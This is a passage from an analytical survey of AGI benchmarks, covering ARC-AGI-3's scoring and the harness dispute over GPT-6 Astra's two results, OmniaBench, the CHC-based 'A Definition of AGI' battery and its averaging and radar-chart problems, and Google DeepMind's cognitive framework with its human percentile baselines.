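HAL takes its tasks from kinds of work that developers already build agents for. The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to test how well a system learns something new. Its co-founder François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*. On this view, a high score on familiar work may only show that a developer used large amounts of training data to produce the skill.

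Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing on the screen changes between moves. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols such as a green light for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and other agents. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

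The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how its software checked the games before release. The software built a map, much like the Reykjavik group's task graphs, of the states a player could reach and the moves between them. It used this map to estimate how often random play would complete a level, and the target was at most once in 10,000 attempts. Developers also compared the programs needed to solve different games. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined.

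ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 held-out ones. The foundation uses 55 of the held-out games to test companies' models and the other 55 for its annual competition. The held-out games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so training on the public set should help developers less. A program that replays human moves can score 100% on the public games.

### Counting moves against a human baseline

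Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one. A typical person would do much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

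For each level, the baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if there is an even number of people. If the baseline is h moves and the agent takes a moves, its score for the level is:

min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline therefore scores 25%. The formula in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the maximum stated in its text is 115%. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a different harness for the games, also applies the cap after squaring.

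Later levels count more towards a game's score. Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 24 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 |

The agent finished four of the five levels, but its weighted scores add up to 8.26 out of 15, so it gets 55.1%. A second cap limits any game's score to the weighted share of levels finished, here 10/15, or 66.7%, so an agent can't make up for an unfinished level by playing the others very efficiently. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

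Only moves in the game count towards the score, so a model loses no points for thinking at length or testing a plan in its own simulation. The human baseline may also be slightly too easy for models to match, because the foundation paid people a bonus for finishing a game but not for using fewer moves. But OpenAI notes that models are not told how they will be scored either.

### Two scores for the same model

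When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the held-out games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a record of 30.2% in July. GPT-6 Astra's later scores of 62.7% and 99.9% came from the foundation's Standard harness and from a second one, the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

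| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. The difference between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. Effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly changes them in the Provider Adapter. One likely reason is that a model has to work out much of the game again if it loses its reasoning after every move, so it benefits more from thinking hard each time.

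OpenAI had found the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

### Equal treatment or an unequal handicap

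The argument for the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same simple interface, with no help designed for the games. ARC Prize had good reason to worry about such help, because a high score from a specialised harness may reflect its designers' ingenuity as much as the model's ability to learn. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three public games. On a variant of another public game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They also raised their score by using another model to replay games that had gone badly and keeping the better result.

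OpenAI argues that the common harness is unfair because it erases its models' reasoning after each move. The company trains its models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and its products keep it too. The comparison with people supports this argument. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people and models received the same information about the games, but people could remember their earlier thinking.

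The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The Provider Adapter gives Astra no hints about the games and no tools for solving them, and the 99.9% score is from held-out games. The 62.7% score also came from a harness, one that suits some models better than others. The Provider Adapter score is the better estimate of what Astra can do when it works as its makers intended. In its cognitive framework, Google DeepMind gives the same reason for testing whole systems.

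It is less useful for ranking companies. If one model runs in its maker's preferred setup and its rival runs in the Standard harness, the difference in their scores may come from the setup. In remarks quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet called this "a potential parity issue" but considered it acceptable if evaluators clearly report the settings and cost. The Standard harness is also more transparent, because anyone can read the notes a model carries forward, whereas the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves is hidden. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels each result with its harness.

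Other leaderboards let models use different harnesses and list the harness beside each score. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional work, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 45.9% in a harness called ALE-Claw, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro in Kimi Code and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, both with 43.4%. The lead is only three of the 122 tasks, so a change of harness could easily reverse it.

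### What a full score on ARC-AGI-3 means

In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By the benchmark's own standard, it now learns these games more efficiently than the people who set the baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

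Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a full score would not prove artificial general intelligence, and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Real work often lacks all three. For example, a person may have to decide what is worth doing and deal with colleagues who change their minds.

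In the newest results, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a Provider Adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the foundation's 2026 competition, where winning programs must be open source and run offline, the company Tufa Labs came first on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. ARC Prize (2026) describes its entry at the halfway stage as a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. Tufa Labs' final score is higher than Astra's score in the Standard harness, but the two systems played different held-out games, and Tufa Labs built its system for this benchmark.

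The foundation had begun work on a fourth version by March 2026 and planned a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026). It is considering how to test whether systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations. Both would be harder to score than a game, because there may be no defined end and no human move count to compare against.

### OmniaBench: one suite, ten capabilities

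ARC-AGI-3 gives a single total score for a narrow kind of task. OmniaBench, which Shen and colleagues released in July 2026, covers a much wider range of tasks and reports results by capability. Its 1,431 tasks cover 354 narrow domains drawn from app stores, product documents and job descriptions. A harder subset of 644 tasks costs less to run.

To build the tasks, software first collects information about a domain and writes a small simulated world for it in Python, with records, rules and tools. In a simulated travel service, the tools might search for hotels, check a customer's budget and make a booking. In one of four methods for writing tasks, the software then works out which tools depend on the results of others, selects a chain of them and writes a request that requires the whole chain. The software runs the solution to check that it works, and people review the tasks. Some tasks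 give all the information at the start, while in others a simulated user reveals it during a conversation.

The ten capabilities include planning, keeping track of changes, using tools, analysing data and working with a user. On the harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.1%. With 644 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the two models are effectively tied. Shen and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in planning, keeping to a user's constraints and changing course after a mistake. For example, an agent might book a hotel over the budget the user gave ten messages earlier.

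As with GSM8K's word problems, a failed task may not show which ability was lacking. If the scorer counts a failed booking against both planning and tool use, an agent that planned well but misused a tool loses planning points for a tool-use error. A developer would still have to read the log of the run to find the cause.

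## A battery from human intelligence testing: "A Definition of AGI"

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its list of abilities to test from the psychology of human intelligence. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The battery has ten parts worth 10% each, and a system that earns all the points counts as AGI. The 33 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped shape the theory behind the list.

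### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and scores on similar tests, such as vocabulary and general knowledge, are usually more strongly correlated. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together, and they treat each group as a sign of a shared ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory classifies human abilities based on about a century of factor analysis studies.

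McGrew combined Raymond Cattell and John Horn's model with John Carroll's three-level model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises McGrew's version as having general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Fluid reasoning, for example, is a broad ability that includes the narrow ability of induction (finding the rule behind a pattern). By the 2000s, publishers had revised almost all the major one-on-one intelligence tests along these lines.

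The idea of using the map for machines is older than the battery. *AI Evaluation* (2014) observed that the broad abilities seem to correspond to subfields of AI, and asked whether evaluators could test these abilities the way they test specific tasks. But according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), most of the later debate about AGI made little use of research on human intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and bodily movement because they wanted to test a system's mind and not its sensors or motors. These are their ten abilities, each with a task of the kind they propose and the two models' scores out of 10:

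| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
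| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story after two days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy a passage within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

### How a system earns points

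Each ability divides into smaller parts, most worth between one and four points. Arithmetic is worth two points, one for sums with numbers of up to five digits and one for simple word problems. A score above 95% on GSM8K earns both points if the grader has checked that the system did not memorise the answers and can handle small changes to the questions.

"A Definition of AGI" tests induction with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing and chooses the shape that completes the pattern. It uses two private sets, each with a version in pictures and a version in words. For each version, a system earns one point if it reaches the human median, or two if it reaches the 90th percentile. GPT-5 earned two of the four points.

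*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) offers a likely explanation for the missing points. Khoja also co-wrote the battery. The best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's puzzles when given a description in words instead of the picture. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models reason well enough but see poorly. But the description may also have made the puzzle easier, because its writer had already picked out the features that matter.

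The tests of memory storage differ more from ordinary benchmarks. In one, the system reads a new 3,000-word story with several interlocking plots, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then answers questions about the characters and their motives. The grader has to ask these questions in a new session so that the system can't reread the story in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Other tests check whether the system remembers a user's preferences or a newly taught procedure a week later.

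Many of the pass marks are strict, so a score of zero does not always mean that a system lacks the ability. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system has to be proficient at every skill in that part, and the pass mark on each of the five benchmarks is 80%. GPT-5 got zero, yet Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of one of these benchmarks, a test of spatial reasoning on which people average 88.9%. The four points for not inventing facts require an error rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5's error rate was above 30%, and a later model that cut it to 6% would get the same score.

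A lenient scoring rule can hide a failure in the same way. A system gets full marks for science if it is proficient in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, even if it knows nothing about the third.

### The zero for memory

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total, mainly because it could process images and sound, read much longer texts and do far more mathematics. Both models scored zero for memory storage. Their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, stayed fixed after release, so nothing from one session could carry over to the next.

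A long context window can disguise this gap. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, notes that a system can have a huge window and still keep nothing between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their example is a programmer who loads an entire codebase into the window each time, which is expensive and doesn't scale to weeks of accumulated work.

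The battery's rules also ban external tools, such as internet search, during these tests. A grader therefore has to decide whether a file of notes that an agent writes for itself counts as a tool or as part of its memory. This decision could change the score a great deal, as with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Someone hiring an assistant for a long project may not care whether it remembers last week's meeting or reads about it in its own notes. The distinction matters more for the claim that the system has the same abilities as a person.

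Newer models may do better, but they lack published scores. An archived copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' website from August 2026 listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the 2025 scores. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest progress in adapting to unstated rules, an ability that Hendrycks and colleagues link to that benchmark. But this ability is worth only one point in the battery, and a system earns it on a different test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning.

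Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He became more confident in this forecast after seeing the latest models, according to a note added when his article with Hiscott was shared again. A system with no memory storage can't score above 90%, so the forecast depends on developers solving at least half of that problem. Khoja and Hiscott expect this to take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. *Continual Learning*, a blog post on the same result, argues instead that the zero for memory storage makes the arrival of AGI impossible to predict.

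### Whether strengths make up for gaps

If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory storage, its arithmetic mean (the sum of the ten scores divided by ten) is 90, but its geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 0.

The arithmetic mean gives a point the same weight wherever a system earns it, so strength in mathematics can make up for a lack of memory. The geometric mean treats abilities as dependent on each other, so a complete lack of one makes the rest worthless. A translator who works on one document at a time may not need the system to remember anything between sessions, so the arithmetic mean of 90 better describes its value to them. For someone running a six-month project, the geometric mean of 0 is more accurate, though still too low.

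Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but do not fully accept its assumption. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the profile as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored the two models to penalise uneven profiles. The method uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

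M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. Fourati calculates M(p) for values of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average, called the AUC because it corresponds to the area under the curve:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | AUC |
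|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

(Fourati's total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the 57% in the current version of the battery's paper.)

GPT-5's score of 16 depends on how the formula handles zeros. A geometric mean is 0 if any score in the profile is 0, so Fourati's formula replaces each zero with one millionth, on a scale where a full score is 1. Using one thousandth instead would raise the 16 to about 31, and nothing about the model determines which replacement is right.

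The AUC depends less on this choice, but a single gap lowers it sharply. If any score is a true zero, M(p) is 0 for every p from −1 to 0, which is half the range, so the system can't score above 50. The system with nine perfect scores gets about 36. Fourati also considers a version of GPT-5 that scores 30 for memory storage, with all other scores unchanged. On the battery's current scores, that would raise the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and the geometric mean from 0 to 54.

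Fourati supports the AUC by comparing it with results on hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, which is closer to the model's AUC of 24 than to its score of 58. GPT-4 scored 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its AUC of 7. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles a model solves has no fixed relation to an average over ten abilities, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the match.

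The strict pass marks also cause a problem when scores are combined with a geometric mean. Fourati applies geometric means within abilities too, and GPT-5's visual processing score falls from 40 to about 1, partly because of its zero for visual reasoning. But a score of 70.8% on a spatial test does not show a complete lack of the ability. Because a geometric mean is lowered sharply by zeros, it should be used only with scores where zero means the ability is absent.

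### The radar chart

Hendrycks and colleagues show the two profiles on a radar chart, which has ten axes spreading out from a centre, one for each ability. A dot on each axis marks the score, from 0 at the centre to 10 at the rim, and lines join neighbouring dots to form a shape. GPT-5's shape bulges towards mathematics and drops to the centre at memory storage.

Readers also tend to take the size of the shape as a measure of overall ability, which is a mistake. Each pair of neighbouring axes forms a triangle whose area is proportional to the product of the two scores. The shape's share of the full chart is therefore:

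(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + … + s₉s₁₀ + s₁₀s₁) / 1,000

In the published order, the products of GPT-5's adjacent scores are 90, 100, 70, 28, 0, 0, 16, 24, 18 and 27. They add up to 373 out of a possible 1,000, so the shape fills 37.3% of the chart. If the designers had alternated weak and strong abilities, the order could have been memory storage (0), reading and writing (10), speed (3), knowledge (9), working memory (4), auditory processing (6), retrieval (4), reasoning (7), visual processing (4) and mathematics (10). The same scores would then fill only 23.7% of the chart.

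| Model | Total | Area in published order | Smallest possible area | Largest possible area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 9.6% | 1.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 37.3% | 23.7% | 39.4% |

GPT-5's published area is close to the largest that any ordering of the abilities could give, because its three best abilities are next to each other. The published order follows the kinds of ability and may not have been chosen to make the area larger.

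Area also exaggerates progress, since it grows with the square of the scores. GPT-5's total is about 2.1 times GPT-4's, but its shape has 3.9 times the area. A bar chart avoids both problems, because each bar's length depends on only one score and doesn't change with the order of the bars.

### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC describes how abilities vary among people, and AI systems may vary in other ways. A person with excellent mathematics who can't remember anything from yesterday would be a rare medical case, but GPT-5 scored 10 for mathematics and 0 for this kind of memory. Skills that CHC groups under one ability may also vary separately in AI systems. In auditory processing, GPT-5 earned all four points for recognising speech and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds within words. If so, a good score on one auditory test is weak evidence of how a system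 will do on the others.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the critique of general benchmarks with Raji, press this point on their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. They argue that psychologists developed these tests to measure something about people, so anyone who gives the tests to a machine has to establish their construct validity again (Hanna and Bender, 2025).

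Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this, noting that reasoning tests predict how well people do on other mental tests but may not do so for AI. They therefore give reasoning no extra weight. The best defence of the battery is to treat CHC as a list of things that educated adults can do. A grader can check whether a system remembers the story after two days without knowing how its abilities are structured. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, also argues that using an existing list helps, because nobody can quietly drop memory from it after a favoured system fails. But this defence gives up much of what makes human tests useful. A psychologist can infer a broad ability from a few short tests, whereas a grader with just a list learns only about the tasks on it. To find out how machines' abilities group together, researchers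 have to run factor analysis on AI systems' own scores.

### Public questions and guessable answers

Some of the sample questions come from public sources, including GSM8K and material from the College Board, which runs American school examinations. Others are easy to guess. One question about a long film asks whether a dwarf in *Avengers: Infinity War* is taller than Rocket Raccoon and taller than Thor. Both answers are yes, and a model that had read about the film could give them without processing any of the video.

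Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the questions are only illustrations, and that solving them does not prove a system can do the task. They advise graders to rephrase questions or write similar ones, and they keep the Raven's sets private. This makes the battery harder to game than a fixed dataset, but also harder to reproduce, because graders who choose different questions can publish different totals. The two published totals are reported without a margin of error.

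### The weights and the meaning of 100%

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one choice among many. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, but 50% if memory storage, memory retrieval and visual processing counted double instead.

How the battery divides abilities also affects the score. Older versions of CHC treated long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* points out. If the battery did the same, GPT-5 would score 2 out of 10 on the merged ability and 61% overall. Its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54, because the zero would be averaged with a higher score. A designer who wants to penalize gaps therefore has to justify how the abilities are divided as well as the formula.

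Hanna and Bender ask of the total score, "Percent of what?" It is a percentage of the battery's points, not of an educated adult's ability. The pass marks come from separate tests with different standards. A system needs to reach the 90th percentile of people for full marks on Raven's puzzles, and the top grade in American advanced school exams for several parts of general knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone highly proficient in all the tested areas, not merely someone with a degree. Many well-educated adults would fall short of it, but the paper gives no scores for a group of adults who took the whole battery. Google DeepMind's framework is meant to provide such a comparison with people.

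*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" can't define general intelligence, because people differ so much and are good at only some kinds of task. This is less of a problem for a test than for a definition, since an evaluator can name a group of people and report how they did.

### What a perfect score could miss

A system could pass every part of the battery and still be poor at real work. One planning task is to schedule a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights and a meeting with a friend. A system may solve this perfectly but, in real work, never ask whether the client can afford the trip. Real work also requires noticing problems that nobody has assigned and deciding when to stop. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that the definition leaves out autonomous action and does not settle whether performing when prompted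 is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim to measure economic value or predict automation. They point out that many of their tasks need several abilities at once, so the battery does not test abilities only in isolation. Understanding a film, for instance, takes sight, hearing and working memory. But most of the tasks are short and have a clear goal, so trying a system on samples of a job would show more about whether it can do that job.

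### Rejecting the measurement of intelligence

Hanna and Bender's deepest objection is to measuring intelligence on a scale and ranking people by it, which they regard as eugenic at its root. Improving the battery's questions and weights would not resolve this objection. They cite scholars' criticism of Cattell's writings on race and eugenics. In their view, splitting intelligence into ten parts changes nothing if the parts still add up to a single number. They also reject the idea that an AI system has a cognitive profile.

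The history is a good reason to distrust rankings of people's worth, but it does not show that a test of speech transcription gives wrong results. An engineer who doesn't believe in general intelligence can still use the finding that GPT-5 transcribes speech well and forgets everything between sessions. The objection is stronger against the total score, which is useful mainly to someone who already thinks the ten abilities are parts of one quantity.

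## Comparing AI with a sample of people: Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released in March, proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests and reporting how many of the people each system beats. By contrast, a total of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery does not correspond to the scores of any group of people who took it. The DeepMind paper lists abilities and describes a procedure for testing them, but contains no test results.

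### Ten faculties

The list has ten broad abilities, or faculties. Eight are basic, and the last two in the table are composites that draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Producing clear speech or the right key presses |
| Attention | Ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
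| Memory | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing a valid conclusion from a set of facts |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back an impulse, changing approach |
| Problem solving | Finding a solution to a problem in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Responding appropriately to other people |

Hendrycks and colleagues took most of their abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Burnell and colleagues drew more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and treated attention, metacognition and social cognition as separate abilities. They left out speed, which makes up 10% of the score in the older battery, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They propose recording it on every test instead.

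The faculties describe what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. Burnell and colleagues don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, for instance, because an AI system may not have them, but they do separate memory from learning. Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that a meeting has moved to Thursday. An assistant that gives the old day a minute later has failed to learn the change, while one that gives the right day on Monday and the wrong one on Wednesday has forgotten it. A tester who asked only on Wednesday could not tell which failure had occurred.

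Other boundaries are less clear. Psychologists often count the deliberate control of attention as an executive function, so a system that can't ignore distractions could lose marks under both attention and executive functions.

### Requirements for the tests and the people

Evaluators following the protocol test the system, then test people on the same tasks and determine where the system's score falls in the distribution of the people's scores.

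Each task should target a particular ability, so that a failure shows which ability is lacking. The test sets should be private, to prevent contamination, and an independent third party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems fail some of these, and others should reach the limits of human ability. Each faculty also needs tasks in several formats, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores. For example, if a system can recall a story it has read but not one it has heard, its memory is probably not the problem.

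For the human baseline, Burnell and colleagues want a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. These people must receive the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI systems. The sample is limited by education because the comparison is meant to judge how systems will cope with real situations, many of which require knowledge learned at school. ARC-AGI-3's baseline is more selective, because it counts only the people who finished each level.

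### From a raw score to a percentile

Suppose that 200 adults take a 40-item test of attention, with these results:

| Score | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0–23 | 30 |
| 24–27 | 50 |
| 28–30 | 50 |
| 31 | 16 |
| 32–35 | 40 |
| 36–40 | 14 |

An AI system that scores 31 beats the 130 people in the top three rows of the table, or 65% of the sample, and ties with another 16. Burnell and colleagues' rule counts only the people a system outperforms, but some testers also count half of the ties, which would give 69%. Evaluators need to use the same rule for every system.

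With 200 people, the 65% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which accounts only for the chance of having sampled different people. The system's own score may vary too. If it got three fewer items right on a second run, scoring 28, it would beat only 40% of the sample, because so many people score close to the middle. Burnell and colleagues list variation between runs as a main source of uncertainty, along with poor tasks and doubts about construct validity.

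Evaluators also have to combine several tests into one score for each faculty. They could add up the results or use item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues think may be more informative. Averaging the percentiles would be a mistake. Suppose a system beats 70% of people on each of two tests. If people's scores are normally distributed and the tests have a correlation of 0.3, the system beats about 74% of people on the two tests combined, because many people ahead of it on one test are behind it on the other.

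### Reading a profile

The paper includes three profiles of hypothetical systems, using invented human scores. One system falls below the human median on at least one faculty, a second is above the median on all ten, and a third outperforms nearly everyone on all ten. Burnell and colleagues say the first system has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and expect it to struggle in at least some real situations.

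Most people would fit that description. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in 11 would be, so about 91% of people would still be below the median on at least one. The same category would include a system that beat 45% of people on one faculty and 95% on the other nine, and a system that failed at everything. The full profile is therefore much more informative than the category.

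For the strongest system, Burnell and colleagues ask for the 99th percentile on every faculty. Beating the best person in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but they point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to quantify. It depends on one person, and it tends to rise as the sample grows. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the 99th percentile is about 135 however many people take the test. The best score would average about 138 in samples of 100 people and 149 in samples of 1,000. (The paper is not quite consistent about this, since the caption to its third profile describes a system that beats the sample maximum.)

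Estimating the 99th percentile also requires a large sample, because only two people in a group of 200 would score above it. Burnell and colleagues do not say how large the sample should be, but they caution that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability, so even a system at the 99th percentile in every area would need further scrutiny.

### The earlier "Levels of AGI"

Google DeepMind had already proposed stages of progress in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Sohl-Dickstein, Dafoe and colleagues, 2023). It separates performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (the range of tasks it can do). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, summarises the thresholds. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" at the 90th and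 a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counts as a Virtuoso in a narrow domain. General-purpose systems of around 2024 were "Emerging", the level below Competent.

The 2023 rule compared AI with people skilled at the task, but the 2026 rule compares it with a representative sample of adults. Few adults in such a sample can translate Finnish, so a poor translation program could beat 95% of them and still do worse than most professional translators. It would look excellent under the 2026 rule and weak under the 2023 one. The older rule is more useful to someone hiring a translator, but it requires evaluators to decide who counts as skilled at each task.

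According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the older framework for treating every system as either narrow or general and proposed five degrees of generality instead. A profile of ten faculties also avoids this two-way split. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises another problem, that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any revision of the levels remain tied to Google DeepMind, which also builds the systems under test. The 2026 requirement for independent verification would address part of this problem if someone carried out the verification.

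### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how their products work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the model from the rest of the product. Even if they could, the model's score alone would not show how well the product works for its users.

They concede that this makes a system's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large the effect can be.

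Tools also interfere with tests of single faculties. If a system can search the web while it answers questions about historical events, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues would decide for each test which tools to allow, and would require that people in the baseline have the same ones.

Giving people and the system the same access to search makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory. It may also no longer distinguish between people. If nearly everyone scores between 95% and 100% with a search engine, one careless mistake could drop a system below most of the sample. Evaluators could turn search off for memory tests and report a second score with it on, but Burnell and colleagues expect separating systems from their tools to become increasingly impractical.

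### The Kaggle hackathon

Good tests already exist for some faculties, including perception and problem solving, although many are public. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to build a test on Kaggle and try it on leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000: $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

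The results came out on 1 June, according to *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech. One of the $25,000 prizes went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Another went to an entry that commenters on the forum Hacker News considered obviously AI-generated. The article relies on those commenters and does not examine the entry, so it is weak evidence that the entry was AI-generated.

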